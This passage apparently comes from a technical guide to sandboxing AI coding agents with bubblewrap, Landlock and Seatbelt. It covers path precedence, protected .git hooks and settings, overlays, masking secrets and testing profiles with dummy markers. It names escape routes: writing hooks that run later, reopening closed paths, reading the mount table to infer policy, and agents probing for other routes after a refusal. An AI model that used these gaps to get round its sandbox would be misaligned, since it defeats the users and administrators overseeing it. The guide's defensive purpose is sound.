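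To catch this mistake, Ana can start a shell with the same profile and try to create a file in `.git`, which should fail. McCanna provides a script of such tests for his own profile and advises readers to understand it before they run it. A harness that generates profiles can run the same tests automatically after each change to its code.

### When the narrower path wins

Most users of an agent list paths with the access they want instead of writing mounts by hand. The harness turns the list into mounts, so it needs a rule for paths that overlap. According to the April revision of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), Codex applies the entry for the narrower path. The revision's example has three entries, `/repo` with write access, `/repo/a` with no access and `/repo/a/b` with write access.

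| File | Entries that cover it | Narrowest entry | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/repo/index.js` | `/repo` | `/repo` | read and write |
| `/repo/a/notes.txt` | `/repo`, `/repo/a` | `/repo/a` | none |
| `/repo/a/b/test.js` | all three | `/repo/a/b` | read and write |

The helper gets this result from bubblewrap by applying the entries in order from broad to narrow. It starts from the read-only root and mounts `/repo` writable. Next it closes `/repo/a` by covering it with a stand-in directory. Finally it mounts the original `/repo/a/b` writable inside the stand-in.

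The last step works even though `/repo/a` is closed by then, because bubblewrap takes the source of a bind mount from the host's tree, where nothing is covered. The tool can therefore reach `b`, while the rest of the original `/repo/a` stays hidden.

Sorting is enough because a directory's path is always shorter than the paths inside it, so the helper mounts the directory first and can't cover the mounts inside it. In the opposite order, the helper would mount `/repo/a/b`, cover it when it closed `/repo/a`, and then cover both with a writable `/repo`. All three files in the table would be writable, including the one the user wanted to close.

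Alternatively, any refusal could override any permission. Codex applies this rule to network domains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For files, the rule would prevent blocking a large directory while allowing access to a small part of it, a useful pattern that Anthropic's example applies to the home directory.

But the narrower-path rule also lets anyone who can add entries reopen part of a closed directory with a single narrow entry. Claude Code combines the lists from an organisation's settings with those from the user and the project, so a developer could reopen a path that the organisation had closed. Administrators can prevent this by turning on `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore read permissions from outside the organisation's settings.

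### Writes that take effect after the sandbox ends

The shop's files stay on Ana's disk after the sandbox exits, and programs outside the sandbox use them. A command can therefore obey every restriction while it runs and still cause another program to act with Ana's full rights later.

A *hook* is a program in `.git/hooks` that git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the hook would run the next time Ana committed from her own terminal, with access to `.ssh` and `.aws`. The file `.git/config` carries a similar risk because it can name programs for git to start, such as an editor. The harness builds the sandbox profile from the agent's settings file, so a command that can change that file may be able to decide what the next sandbox allows.

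Codex and Claude Code keep such files read-only inside a writable project. OpenAI lists `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` as protected, along with everything under them. If `.git` is a file that points to the real directory elsewhere, Codex protects both. Claude Code denies writes to its `settings.json` files wherever they are. In a linked *worktree*, an extra working copy that shares its history with a main repository, Claude Code lets commands write to the shared `.git` so that `git commit` works. It still blocks writes to `hooks` and `config` in that directory.

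Keeping all of `.git` read-only is simpler and safer, but then the agent cannot commit from inside the sandbox. Ana's build does not commit, so her profile takes the stricter course. For a tool that has to commit, she could replace the `.git` line with three:

```
    --bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
    --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git/hooks /home/ana/shop/.git/hooks \
    --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git/config /home/ana/shop/.git/config \
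```

The line for `.git` makes the directory a mount point, which the kernel does not let a process rename or delete. The directory would be writable without this line, but the tool could then move it aside, even though the hooks inside are protected. The three lines suit a simple repository, but a project with submodules, which are other repositories inside it, has more hooks and configuration files to protect under `.git/modules`.

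The same danger arises outside the project when a user makes more paths writable. Anthropic warns against allowing writes to directories that contain programs on the search path and to shell startup files such as `.bashrc`, because other programs will run what they find there. McCanna's profile has this kind of gap. He runs the whole agent inside bubblewrap and mounts `~/.claude` writable so that it stays logged in, but that directory also contains Claude Code's user settings. Mounting `settings.json` read-only after that mount would close the gap. His profile also leaves the project's `.git` writable.

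No profile can protect every file that runs later, because the agent's job is to write code that Ana will run. A line added to `package.json` also executes with her rights the next time she runs `npm run build` in her own terminal. But Git tracks `package.json`, so a change to it appears when Ana reviews the agent's work with `git diff`. A new hook would not appear there, because Git does not track the contents of `.git`.

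### Protected files that do not exist yet

A read-only mount protects an existing file, but if the shop has no `.codex` directory, a command could create one and put settings in it. The profile therefore has to prevent commands from creating anything with that name.

A plain `--ro-bind` cannot protect a file that does not exist yet, because bubblewrap stops with an error when the source is missing and never starts the command. `--ro-bind-try` skips a missing source and continues. That suits an optional system file but not a file that needs protection, because the profile would look complete while the tool could still create the file.

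If part of a protected path does not exist, Codex's helper mounts `/dev/null` over the first missing part. For example, if the protected path is `.codex/config.toml` and `.codex` does not exist, the helper mounts `/dev/null` at `.codex`, and the tool can no longer create a directory there. The helper does the same if part of a protected path is a symbolic link. Otherwise the tool could point the link somewhere else, and the protection would remain on the old target.

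OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on when this applies. The helper's notes describe stand-ins for missing protected paths in general, whereas the security page says that `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only when they exist as directories. If the security page is exact, those names are unprotected in a project that lacks the directories. A user can avoid this uncertainty by creating both as empty directories before the agent starts.

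Bubblewrap has to mount the stand-in over an existing file, so if there is none, it creates an empty read-only one. Since the shop is a writable bind mount, that file also appears in the real shop directory and remains after the sandbox ends, unless the harness deletes it. Ana might later find an empty file called `.codex` in her project. Creating the file also exposes bubblewrap versions before 0.12.0 to the symbolic-link flaw from the previous section, so a harness that reserves names this way needs version 0.12.0 or later, or a distribution's corrected package.

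The wrong Bubblewrap option can overwrite a real file on disk. Suppose Ana wants the build to find a harmless `.env` with a test password. The option `--file` copies prepared text to a path in the new tree, but if it comes after the shop's `--bind` line, it writes through the mount and replaces her real `.env`. In January 2024, someone complained in Bubblewrap's *Issues*, the project's list of reported problems, that this is not obvious. The option `--ro-bind-data` instead puts the text in a temporary file and mounts that over `.env`, leaving the original unchanged.

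### Overlay mounts

All these precautions are needed because the tool can write to the real project. An *overlay mount* avoids this by stacking one directory on another and presenting them as one. The tool reads files from the lower directory. When it first changes a file, the kernel copies that file to the upper directory and changes the copy. According to Bubblewrap (2024), version 0.11.0 added options for overlays in October 2024.

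Ana can switch to an overlay by replacing the `--bind` line for the shop with two lines:

```
    --overlay-src /home/ana/shop \
    --tmp-overlay /home/ana/shop \
```

`--overlay-src` names the lower directory, and `--tmp-overlay` mounts the result. The upper directory is in the sandbox's tmpfs, in a place that neither the host nor the tool can reach directly. The build can now delete `dist`, rewrite the source code or install a hook, and these changes are discarded when the sandbox ends. Ana asked only whether the shop still builds, so she needs just the exit status and the messages. If bubblewrap has to create a placeholder for a missing file, it puts that in the upper directory too, so the project is unchanged.

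An overlay does not restrict reading. The tool can open every file in the lower directory, so the line that masks `.env` is still needed and has to come after the overlay. The changes also take up memory, because they are stored in a tmpfs. The `--size` option can limit an ordinary `--tmpfs` mount, but not the upper directory of an overlay, so a build that writes several gigabytes may exhaust the machine's memory.

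If Ana wants to keep the agent's changes, `--overlay` stores them in a directory on disk:

```
    --overlay-src /home/ana/shop \
    --overlay /home/ana/review/new /home/ana/review/work /home/ana/shop \
```

After the run, `review/new` contains every file that the tool created or changed, along with special markers for those it deleted. Ana can inspect them and copy what she wants into the shop. `review/work` is for the kernel's use and must be an empty directory on the same file system as `review/new`. The read-only line for `.git` is worth keeping in this version, because without it the tool could create a hook that Ana might copy into the shop with the other new files.

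Neither the lower nor the upper directory may contain the other, so Ana has to keep `review` outside the shop. Otherwise, the mount fails or behaves unpredictably, depending on the kernel version. What the tool sees is also undefined if someone changes the lower directory while the overlay is in use. If Ana edits the source code during a long build, the result may not match either version of her files.

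A third form, `--ro-overlay`, merges two or more directories without allowing any writes. If the same file exists in several of them, the tool sees the one from the directory listed last in the profile. The kernel's mount option takes the layers in the opposite order, which can confuse a profile author who has used overlays elsewhere.

### What control over execution amounts to

The Linux mount flag `noexec` stops the kernel from starting programs stored in a mount. Bubblewrap never adds it to the directories that a profile provides. The source code for the flags it does set in version 0.11.0 is split between the main program and *bind-mount.c*, which handles bind mounts.

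| Kind of mount | Flags that bubblewrap adds |
|---|---|
| `--bind` | `nosuid`, `nodev` |
| `--ro-bind` | `nosuid`, `nodev`, read-only |
| `--dev-bind` | `nosuid` |
| `--tmpfs` | `nosuid`, `nodev` |
| `--proc`, with a separate PID namespace | `nosuid`, `nodev`, `noexec` |
| Overlay mounts | none |

`nodev` disables device files. According to Arch Linux's manual page on mounting, `nosuid` makes the kernel ignore the setuid bit and any capabilities attached to a program file. The no-new-privileges flag already keeps setuid programs such as `sudo` from gaining rights, so `nosuid` is a second safeguard. Overlays lack these flags, but this makes little difference, because no-new-privileges still applies and the kernel disables device files on any file system mounted from inside a user namespace.

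When bubblewrap bind-mounts a directory, it keeps the flags that the host's mount already has and adds its own. It does the same for other file systems mounted below that directory. A `noexec` set by the administrator therefore remains in force. A user asked how to lift it for Steam, which needed to run a program from a home directory mounted that way. Alexander Larsson, who wrote the bind-mount code, replied that an unprivileged program should not be able to undo the administrator's choice (*Specifying "exec" for the sandboxed home mount*, 2018).

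Without `noexec`, a tool can write a new program to the shop or to `/tmp` and run it. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on many machines, has the same gap. *KEP-5855*, a Kubernetes proposal to let users set these flags, explains that an attacker can download a program to any writable volume and run it, even if the container's root filesystem is read-only.

The manual page lists no option for adding `noexec`, so Ana could apply it to the shop only by keeping her projects on a file system that an administrator has mounted with that flag. That would probably break her build. Many JavaScript projects use esbuild, a bundler that npm installs as a compiled program inside the project directory, and the kernel would refuse to run it.

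The flag would not stop an agent from running its own code either. Node, Python, Perl and the shell are *interpreters*, programs that read instructions from a file and carry them out. When Node runs a script from the shop, the kernel starts Node from `/usr`, where execution is allowed, and Node reads the script as data. Ana's build needs both Node and the shell, so the agent can run any JavaScript or shell script it writes.

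Leaving programs out of the tree prevents the tool from running them, but this matters less than it seems to. If the profile omitted `curl`, a common download program, the agent could write a replacement in a few lines of JavaScript. Neither program could download anything under Ana's profile, because the sandbox's separate network namespace gives it no network access. Setuid programs are different because they have rights that the agent cannot reproduce by writing code, but bubblewrap takes those rights away.

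Restricting what a tool can execute becomes useful when the tool has a single narrow purpose. For example, a harness can offer the model a text search and start the search program directly, without a shell. The tool's profile can then contain only that program, the libraries it needs and a read-only view of the source code. With no interpreter or writable directory in the sandbox, the model can choose what to search for but cannot run its own code, unless the search program has a flaw. A general shell tool cannot have such a narrow profile, so it has to be limited by restricting which files and network its processes can reach.

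## How a forbidden path is hidden from a tool

Ana's profile hides her secrets in two ways. It never mounts `.ssh` and `.aws`, and it covers `.env` with `/dev/null`. Both methods keep the contents from the tool, but they differ in the errors the tool gets, whether the tool can still see the path's name, and how long the protection lasts.

### The bubblewrap options for each treatment

A profile that starts with an empty root needs no option to leave a path out. Leaving out a file inside a mounted directory is harder. Ana could mount `src`, `package.json` and the rest of the shop's directory one by one, without `.env`, but any file the build created beside them would disappear when the sandbox exits. It is simpler to move the password out of the directory, for example to `/home/ana/secrets/shop.env`, if the program that needs it can read it from there.

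The persistent overlay from the previous section can also hide a path. If Ana deletes `.env` inside such a sandbox, later sandboxes that use the same upper directory won't contain the file, but the original stays in the shop.

To mask a directory, a profile mounts an empty tmpfs over it with `--tmpfs`. To mask a file, it can mount an empty file in its place:

```
    --ro-bind-data 3 /home/ana/shop/.env \
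```

The number 3 stands for the open file that supplies the data. Ana has to end the whole command with `3</dev/null`. The shell then opens `/dev/null` under that number, so bubblewrap has no data to copy.

Bubblewrap has no option that simply refuses access to a path. A profile can get the same result with a stand-in that nobody has permission to open:

```
    --perms 000 --ro-bind-data 3 /home/ana/shop/.env \
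    --perms 000 --tmpfs /home/ana/shop/private \
    --remount-ro /home/ana/shop/private \
```

According to Arch Linux's manual page, `--perms` affects only the operation that follows it, so each stand-in needs its own `--perms`. The last line keeps the tool from changing the permissions back, which it could otherwise do because the tmpfs belongs to Ana's account. The tool is denied access to these paths, although each is only an empty file or directory inside the sandbox.

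The table shows what a tool running as Ana gets under each treatment. In the last row, Landlock denies access but leaves the real file in place.

| Treatment | List the parent | Ask for the size | Open to read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Name missing | "No such file or directory" | "No such file or directory" | Creates a new file if the parent is writable |
| Masked file (`--ro-bind-data`) | Name shown | 0 bytes | Opens, with no contents | "Read-only file system" |
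| Masked directory (`--tmpfs`) | Name shown | Size of an empty directory | Lists nothing | Works, but the files vanish with the sandbox |
| File covered by `/dev/null` (`--ro-bind`) | Name shown | 0 bytes, marked as a device | "Permission denied" | "Permission denied" |
| Denied by a stand-in with mode 000 | Name shown | Size of the empty stand-in | "Permission denied" | "Permission denied" |
| Denied by Landlock | Name shown | The real size | "Permission denied" | "Permission denied" |

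A tool cannot delete or rename the stand-ins, because each is a mount point. A process that keeps root's capabilities may ignore mode 000 permissions, but it would still find nothing inside the stand-ins.

ArchWiki's *Bubblewrap examples* includes a sandbox for the archive program p7zip that hides some paths by leaving them out and another by masking it. The sandbox mounts only three programs into `/usr/bin`, so a listing there shows only those three. It also mounts a tmpfs over `/usr/lib/modules`, so that directory still exists but appears empty.

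If git tracks a masked file such as `secrets.yml`, it treats the file's contents as deleted, so a tool that is allowed to commit could record the empty version in the project's history. This is rarely a problem for `.env` files because most projects are set up to have git ignore them.

### Why `/dev/null` does not read as an empty file

When Ana's build tries to open `.env`, it gets "Permission denied" rather than an empty file. The sandbox has put `/dev/null` in place of `.env`, and `/dev/null` is a device file. `--ro-bind` sets the `nodev` flag, which makes the kernel refuse to open device files on that mount. Outside a sandbox, `/dev/null` reads as empty and discards whatever a program writes to it.

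The contents are just as safe either way, but a build may behave differently. A program that first checks whether `.env` is an ordinary file finds a device and may carry on without it, while one that opens the file without checking gets an error and may stop. If that error stops Ana's build, she can replace the line with the `--ro-bind-data` version, which lets the build open `.env` as an empty file.

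With `--dev-bind`, the device would remain usable, so `.env` would read as empty, and writes to it would appear to succeed but be lost. Writing to the read-only empty file produces an error instead.

### The name and the mount table

A mask hides a file's contents but not its name. The tool gets the listing of `/home/ana/shop` from the real directory, which still has an entry for `.env`. The name alone reveals that the project probably has a password file, and a name such as `acme-merger-contract.pdf` may itself be confidential.

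The sandbox's mount table also lists the covered path. The kernel publishes this table in `/proc/self/mountinfo`, with one line for each mount, and any process can read its own. In Ana's sandbox, one line gives `/home/ana/shop/.env` as the mount point and `/dev/null` as the source. *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, Google's guide to the sandbox in its coding agent, suggests running `mount` inside a sandbox to inspect its mounts.

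Bubblewrap needs this table too. In the source code copy from CentOS, a Linux distribution, bubblewrap looks up each new bind mount in the table before setting the mount's flags. Leaving `--proc` out of the profile would hide the table from the tool, but many programs need `/proc`. Even without the table, a tool could recognise a stand-in from its file status, which includes the number of the file system that holds it. This number usually differs from the parent directory's.

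Only leaving the path out of the sandbox removes it from both the listing and the table. `/home/ana/.aws` appears in neither, because Ana's profile mounts nothing there and the tmpfs used as her home directory never had an entry for it. The tool may still find the directory mentioned in a script or README in the shop.

Codex does not try to hide the names of forbidden paths. *Surface filesystem permission profiles in prompt context* (bolinfest, May 2026) added the forbidden paths and patterns to the text Codex gives the model, marking each as something the model cannot ask to have opened. Previously, that text summarised the permissions as a general sandbox mode, which could leave out such entries. A reviewer approved the change but worried that a badly written profile could make the added text grow without limit.

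### How Codex covers files and directories

Codex hides a forbidden path behind an empty stand-in with mode 000. For a directory, the code in OpenAI's *linux-sandbox* mounts an empty tmpfs and then makes it read-only. For a file, it mounts an empty read-only file. It needs both methods because Linux can't mount a file over a directory. The code opens `/dev/null` to supply the file's empty contents and keeps it open until bubblewrap starts, because `--ro-bind-data` requires an open file descriptor.

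A forbidden directory needs slightly wider permissions if the profile reopens something inside it, as with `/repo/a/b` in the previous section's example. With mode 000 on `/repo/a`, no process could pass through it to reach `b`. *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, a Rust package that appears to derive from Codex's helper, uses mode 111 instead, which lets a process reach `b` by name but not list the directory. The package also creates the mount point for `b` before it makes the tmpfs read-only, because bubblewrap could not create it afterwards.

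These masks once failed because Codex had introduced a more detailed format for file permissions but still built the mounts from the older one, which could not express a forbidden path inside a writable directory. Converting to the older format dropped such entries, so the sandbox could expose the paths they named. OpenAI fixed this by passing the detailed format to the code that builds the mounts.

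### Patterns, and files that appear after launch

A user who doesn't know where all the password files are can forbid every file that matches a pattern. In Codex, the entry `"**/*.env" = "deny"` covers files ending in `.env` at any depth of the project. Earlier versions used `none` instead of `deny`. Bubblewrap accepts only specific paths, so Codex first has to turn the pattern into a list of matching files.

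According to OpenAI's notes on the helper, Codex does this with `rg`, a fast search program, using `--hidden` to include names that start with a dot and `--no-ignore` to include files that git ignores. Omitting either option would make the search miss `.env`. If `rg` is not installed, the helper uses its own search routine. If `rg` fails for any other reason, the helper stops without starting the command, because an incomplete list would silently leave some secrets uncovered.

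A search can also miss files without failing. Scanning every directory of a large project before each command takes time, so Codex has a setting, `glob_scan_max_depth`, that limits how deep the scan goes. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the manual page for Codex's permission profiles, gives 3 as an example, and suggests listing `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env` as an alternative. Neither would cover `services/payments/config/.env`, which is one level deeper. Checking how deep the project's secrets are before setting a limit helps avoid this.

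The pattern `**/*.env` matches `.env` and `staging.env` but misses `.env.production`, `.env.local` and `.env~`, the name some editors give to a backup copy of `.env`. Adding `**/.env*` would hide all three, but it would also hide harmless templates such as `.env.example` that the agent may need to read.

Expansion happens once, before the sandbox starts, and the mounts don't change afterward. If Ana creates `staging.env` in the shop while a sandboxed command is running, the file immediately appears in the sandbox through the writable mount, and nothing covers it. Codex builds a new sandbox for each command, so the next command's search finds the file. Until then, the file stays visible for as long as the current command runs, which is a short time for a build but can be days for a development server.

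Even a file that the profile covers with a mount can become readable while the sandbox is running. Programs in Ana's terminal are in a different mount namespace, where `.env` is an ordinary file that they can delete or replace. According to the Linux man-pages, when one of them does so, the kernel removes the mount that covered the file in the sandbox. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. If Ana changes the password in `.env` with such an editor during a long-running command, the command can read the new file.

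A harness can reduce both gaps by keeping sandboxes short-lived and ending old ones before it relies on a changed file. Keeping secrets out of the project removes the problem, because a new file in `/home/ana/secrets` never appears in a sandbox that does not mount that directory.

### Other tools that use these treatments

*ai-jail*, an open-source wrapper by the developer akitaonrails, uses bubblewrap on Linux to run a whole coding agent in one sandbox. It has separate options for masking a path and denying access to it. `--mask .env` replaces the file with an empty one, while `--deny-path .env` makes reading, listing and writing fail with "Permission denied". The documentation recommends `--deny-path` for project secrets.

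In the home directory, *ai-jail* hides paths mostly by leaving them out. It starts with an empty tmpfs and never mounts `.ssh`, `.aws` or `.gnupg`. But by default it adds back most of the other hidden directories, including `.config` with write access, and covers only a few subdirectories there, so the hosting company's token in Ana's `.config` would be readable. The `--private-home` option leaves these directories out, but the agent then has no login or settings unless the user mounts them again.

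Patterns in *ai-jail* also match only files that exist when it builds the sandbox. If a pattern matches nothing, the program prints a warning and skips it. Since the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, a matching file created later can stay visible for a full working session. Users can exempt files from a pattern with `--mask-except`, for instance to hide every `*.key` file except those in a build directory. An exempted file normally becomes readable and writable again, so the documentation recommends making exceptions as narrow as possible.

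*ai-jail* also masks its own configuration file, so that the agent cannot read the policy and look for ways around it. However, the mount table still lists each covered path, and an agent that read it could reconstruct much of the policy, though not the comments or the original patterns.

Gemini CLI's container sandbox mounts the current project at the same path as on the host, so a tool in the sandbox can read a `.env` in the project. Directories outside the project are absent unless the user lists them in the `SANDBOX_MOUNTS` setting. Google's guide lists no separate setting for forbidden paths. But a `SANDBOX_MOUNTS` entry can have different source and destination paths, so a user should be able to mask `.env` by mounting an empty file over it.

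When a sandboxed command fails with a permission error, Gemini CLI can recognise the error and ask the user to approve wider access for that run. If the sandbox puts an empty file in place of the forbidden one, the file opens normally, so there is no permission error to trigger the request.

### Refusal by rule in Landlock and Seatbelt

When Landlock blocks a tool from opening a file, the tool can still see the file's name, size and modification date, because Landlock does not restrict requests for a file's status. For example, a tool could see that `.env` is 212 bytes long and was changed yesterday, without being able to read it.

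Landlock's rules grant access to a directory and everything below it. In the versions of the interface that *ai-jail* uses, no rule can exclude a single file. To block access to `.env`, a harness would have to grant read access separately to everything else in the directory, instead of to the directory itself. The build could then not read a new file that it had created at the top level of the shop. Landlock therefore suits broad limits better than exceptions inside a project. Codex keeps an older Landlock mode as a fallback, but according to OpenAI it uses bubblewrap for policies that close paths inside open directories. Codex rejects such a policy on a machine that cannot support it.

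macOS has no bubblewrap. Its built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, also works by rules, but these can deny as well as allow, and they can describe paths with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Codex translates `**/*.env` into such a rule. Seatbelt checks the rule whenever a process tries to use a file, so it also covers a file created five minutes after launch. The depth limit therefore has no role there, and OpenAI lists it only for Linux and Windows.

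On a Mac, a tool that tries to access a forbidden path usually gets the error "Operation not permitted". Seatbelt cannot mount anything, so *ai-jail* can only approximate its Linux behaviour on macOS. Its private home directory is an empty tmpfs on Linux, but on macOS it is the real directory with reading and writing denied. The same setting can therefore make a file appear missing on Linux but cause a permission error on macOS. According to the *ai-jail* project, Apple has also deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command *ai-jail* uses to reach Seatbelt, so the command could disappear.

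### Symbolic and hard links

A symbolic link inside the sandbox cannot bypass a mask. The kernel follows the link in the sandbox's own tree, so a link to `.env` leads to the stand-in and a link to `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` is broken. Programs outside the sandbox follow the same link in Ana's full tree, where the real file exists. A harness that reads project files from outside the sandbox should therefore check where a path ends after following all its links, not only that it starts in the shop.

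Links matter more when the forbidden path is itself a link. If `.env` is a link to `config/dev.env`, a tool can read the password under either name, so the profile has to cover the target. When bubblewrap mounts something on a link, the kernel follows the link and puts the mount on the target, so a mask for a file usually covers the target too.

The code that chooses the stand-in has to check whether a link leads to a file or a directory. If it treats a link to a directory as a file, the mount fails. Several Codex users reported that sandboxes would not start because of links in their project paths. OpenAI described an April 2026 fix that resolves the link first and then covers or protects the target. The error had stopped commands from running at all, so it exposed nothing. In a whole-machine profile, the target may be outside the project and needs to be covered there too.

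A hard link is a second name for the same file, and neither name points to the other. A mask covers only the name it is placed on. If a backup script has made `old/settings` a hard link to `.env`, the tool can read the password under that name. Ana can look for such names from her own terminal with `find /home/ana -samefile /home/ana/shop/.env`. Once the mask is in place, the tool cannot create such a link, because it would be linking to the stand-in, and the kernel does not allow hard links across mounts.

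### Second copies of a secret

A profile forbids paths, but Ana wants to protect a password, which may be in several files. The project's history is a likely place. If she once committed `.env` and later removed it, the old version is still in `.git`, and `git show` prints it. Ana's read-only mount of `.git` does not prevent this. The sandbox in the code editor Zed also leaves git's data readable but not writable, according to Zed.

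Other copies come from ordinary use of the project:

- A bundler may write values from `.env` into the JavaScript files in `dist`.
- A server that prints its settings at startup puts the password in its log.
- An editor may leave a backup or recovery file after a crash.
- A database dump or a compressed copy of the project may contain the whole file.
- The harness keeps transcripts of earlier sessions, which include the contents of `.env` if the agent read it before Ana changed the profile.

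The transcripts are often in the agent's own directory, such as `~/.claude` or `~/.codex`. Ana's profile leaves out the home directory, but *ai-jail* mounts both of these directories by default so that the agent stays logged in. Under a whole-machine profile, file-system snapshots and backup disks can hold further copies at paths that nobody thought to forbid.

Ana can search the project from her own terminal, outside the sandbox:

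```
read -rs secret
grep -rlF -- "$secret" /home/ana/shop
git -C /home/ana/shop log --all --oneline -S"$secret"
```

The first line reads the password from the keyboard without showing it or saving it in the shell's history. The second lists the files that contain it as plain text. Git compresses the versions it stores, so `grep` can't find the password in them, and the third line uses git to list the commits that added or removed it.

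If the history contains the password, Ana could cover `.git` with a tmpfs, but then the build couldn't use git. Rewriting the history removes the old version from her repository but not from copies other people have made. Changing the password is the dependable remedy, because the old one in those copies then stops working. It also helps if the password in the shop only opens a test database with invented customers. Secrets that reach a tool through environment variables have no path to cover, and a later section deals with them.

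### A test with a dummy secret

To check the profile, Ana can put a made-up secret in `.env` and look for it in what the tools return. She first saves the profile as a script, `/home/ana/bin/in-sandbox`, with `"$@"` in place of `npm run build` so that it runs any command she gives it. The script is outside the shop, where the agent cannot change it. She then runs these lines from her own terminal:

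```
hidden="hidden-$(openssl rand -hex 16)"
allowed="allowed-$(openssl rand -hex 16)"
printf '\nSANDBOX_TEST=%s\n' "$hidden" >> /home/ana/shop/.env
printf '%s\n' "$allowed" > /home/ana/shop/src/sandbox-test.txt

/home/ana/bin/in-sandbox grep -ra "" /home/ana > /home/ana/seen.txt 2>&1
grep -cF "$allowed" /home/ana/seen.txt
grep -cF "$hidden" /home/ana/seen.txt
```

The first two lines generate two random markers that are very unlikely to occur by chance. Ana puts one in the forbidden file and the other in an ordinary source file. The sandboxed `grep` prints every line it can read under `/home/ana`, and Ana's own shell saves the output outside the sandbox.

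The last two lines count the markers and should give 1 for `allowed` and 0 for `hidden`. The test needs the `allowed` marker because if the sandbox failed to start, the output would contain only an error message and the count for `hidden` would still be 0. If `hidden` appears, `grep -F "$hidden" /home/ana/seen.txt` shows which file it came from, because the sandboxed `grep` prints a file name before each line.

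Ana should also run `in-sandbox cat .env`, which should print "Permission denied". She can test directories the same way by putting a different marker in a new file in `.aws` and another in `.ssh`, so that any marker in the output identifies the directory that leaked.

This tests the profile, but the agent may have other tools that don't use it. So Ana starts the agent as usual, asks it to show the database settings with its file reader, its search tool and its shell, and then searches the session's transcript for the hidden marker. She must not type the marker in her request, since that would put it in the transcript. OpenAI has a similar automated test for Codex, which forbids `**/*.env`, tries to read a secret through two command tools, and checks that the contents never reach the model.

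Ana tests the gap for replaced files separately. She opens a shell with `in-sandbox sh`, saves `.env` in her usual editor from another window, and tries again to read the file in the sandboxed shell. If the marker now appears, she knows that her editor replaces files when it saves, and that she has to close running sandboxes before she edits a secret. Afterwards, she deletes `seen.txt`, the test file in `src` and the dummy line in `.env`.

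## Why hide a path instead of refusing access to it

The build cannot read the password in Ana's `.env` whether the file is absent, masked or denied. But these treatments differ in what else they reveal, how programs and models react to them, and how easily a profile's author can get them wrong. Four arguments for hiding are each partly true: file names and sizes are themselves information, a tool cannot act on a file it has no way to name, the profile's author does not have to list every possible spelling of an absent path, and a refusal provokes further attempts.

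### Names and sizes as information

A refusal confirms that a path exists. If a malicious plugin in Ana's build tries `/home/ana/.aws` and gets "Permission denied", the error reveals that she uses Amazon's cloud and probably has credentials for it. Under Landlock, the plugin could also read the size and date of each file whose name it guessed. If the sandbox hides the directory, the plugin gets the same error as on a machine where nobody has ever installed Amazon's tools.

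OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like operating system, has a system call named `unveil` that lets a program limit its own view of the file system. According to the *unveil* manual page, the first call hides everything except the path it names. Later calls add more paths, each with its own rights to read, write, execute or create. Any path that the calls do not cover gives the same error as a missing file, so the error does not reveal whether the path exists. "Permission denied" appears only if the program has listed the path but attempts something its rights do not include, such as writing to a read-only file.

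Early versions of OpenBSD's unveil still leaked some names. Common library functions check every directory on the way to a file, so OpenBSD at first let a program inspect all the parents of a permitted path. Version 6.5 ended this, according to OpenBSD's *Intermediate "Hidden" unveils*. OpenBSD's *What's left to do?* lists another leak to fix later, in which a program could learn whether a hidden directory existed by requesting a permitted file along a path that passed through it. The program already could not access that directory's contents, so the developers evidently thought its existence worth protecting too.

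Hiding names is somewhat useful to Ana in her home directory but of little use in the shop, where the name `.env` reveals almost nothing because nearly every web project has one. When a name is itself confidential, only hiding the path keeps it from the agent.

### What a tool cannot name

Bubblewrap's private file trees closely resemble those of Plan 9, a research operating system built at Bell Labs. *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9*, written by Pike, Presotto and colleagues in the early 1990s, describes how each process assembles its own view of the available files and services. Plan 9's `bind` call makes an existing file or directory visible at a second place, much as `--bind` does in a profile.

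The purpose was mostly convenience. On a computer with a MIPS processor, for example, Plan 9 binds `/mips/bin` to `/bin`, so a script can run the right programs from `/bin` without specifying the type of processor. Plan 9 has no global name space, but its designers noted that a process works sensibly only if its private name space follows shared conventions. This also applies to sandboxes. A shell script needs `/bin/sh`, and an agent that has read the shop's README may look for a `.env`.

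Capsicum, a sandbox framework for FreeBSD, turned the same idea into a security mechanism. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes how a program first opens what it needs and then enters *capability mode*, which neither it nor its children can leave. From then on, it cannot look up a file by its full path. It can only use the files and directories it holds handles to, and each handle has a list of permitted operations. If it holds a handle to `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7` there, but a request for `../etc/passwd` from there fails. Capsicum calls these restricted handles *capabilities*, and they are unrelated to the Linux capabilities that bubblewrap drops. *Towards oblivious sandboxing* describes the extreme case, in which a process holds no capabilities and can open nothing. Such a process cannot affect any other process, but it can't do useful work either.

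An empty-root profile gives Ana much of this benefit without changes to any program. A tool can still try to open `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`, but the path does not exist inside the sandbox. The attempt also fails if the tool uses a relative path, follows a symbolic link or builds the name at run time, so Ana does not have to anticipate these variants.

A harness that refuses access by comparing text can miss some of the ways to reach a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 77, the harness's rules for its built-in file tools did not apply to the shell, so a shell command could open a file that the file reader refused to open. In 52, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked a command's text rather than its effect on files.

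However, this compares hiding with a weak form of refusal. Landlock checks access after the kernel has found the file, so the spelling of the path doesn't affect it either. Masks, by contrast, may need several entries for one file. The *Security Policy* of agent-sandbox, a wrapper for coding agents on shared research computers, describes a case where a parent directory is a symbolic link on the host. The wrapper masks the file at both the path as written and the path it resolves to, because a mask at the resolved path alone would miss access through the written one. Ana doesn't have to list spellings because her profile specifies what the tool may reach, and the same would be true if everything else produced "Permission denied".

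### How agents react to a refusal

An agent that gets "Permission denied" can infer that the file exists and that a rule blocks access to it, so it may look for another way to reach the file or request wider access. After "No such file or directory", it may move on. Part of this difference comes from the harness rather than the model. Gemini CLI, for example, offers wider access after a permission error.

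Zhong and colleagues measured something close to this. They gave several agents 112 small tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file, and counted the tool calls. Most of the tasks need only one call.

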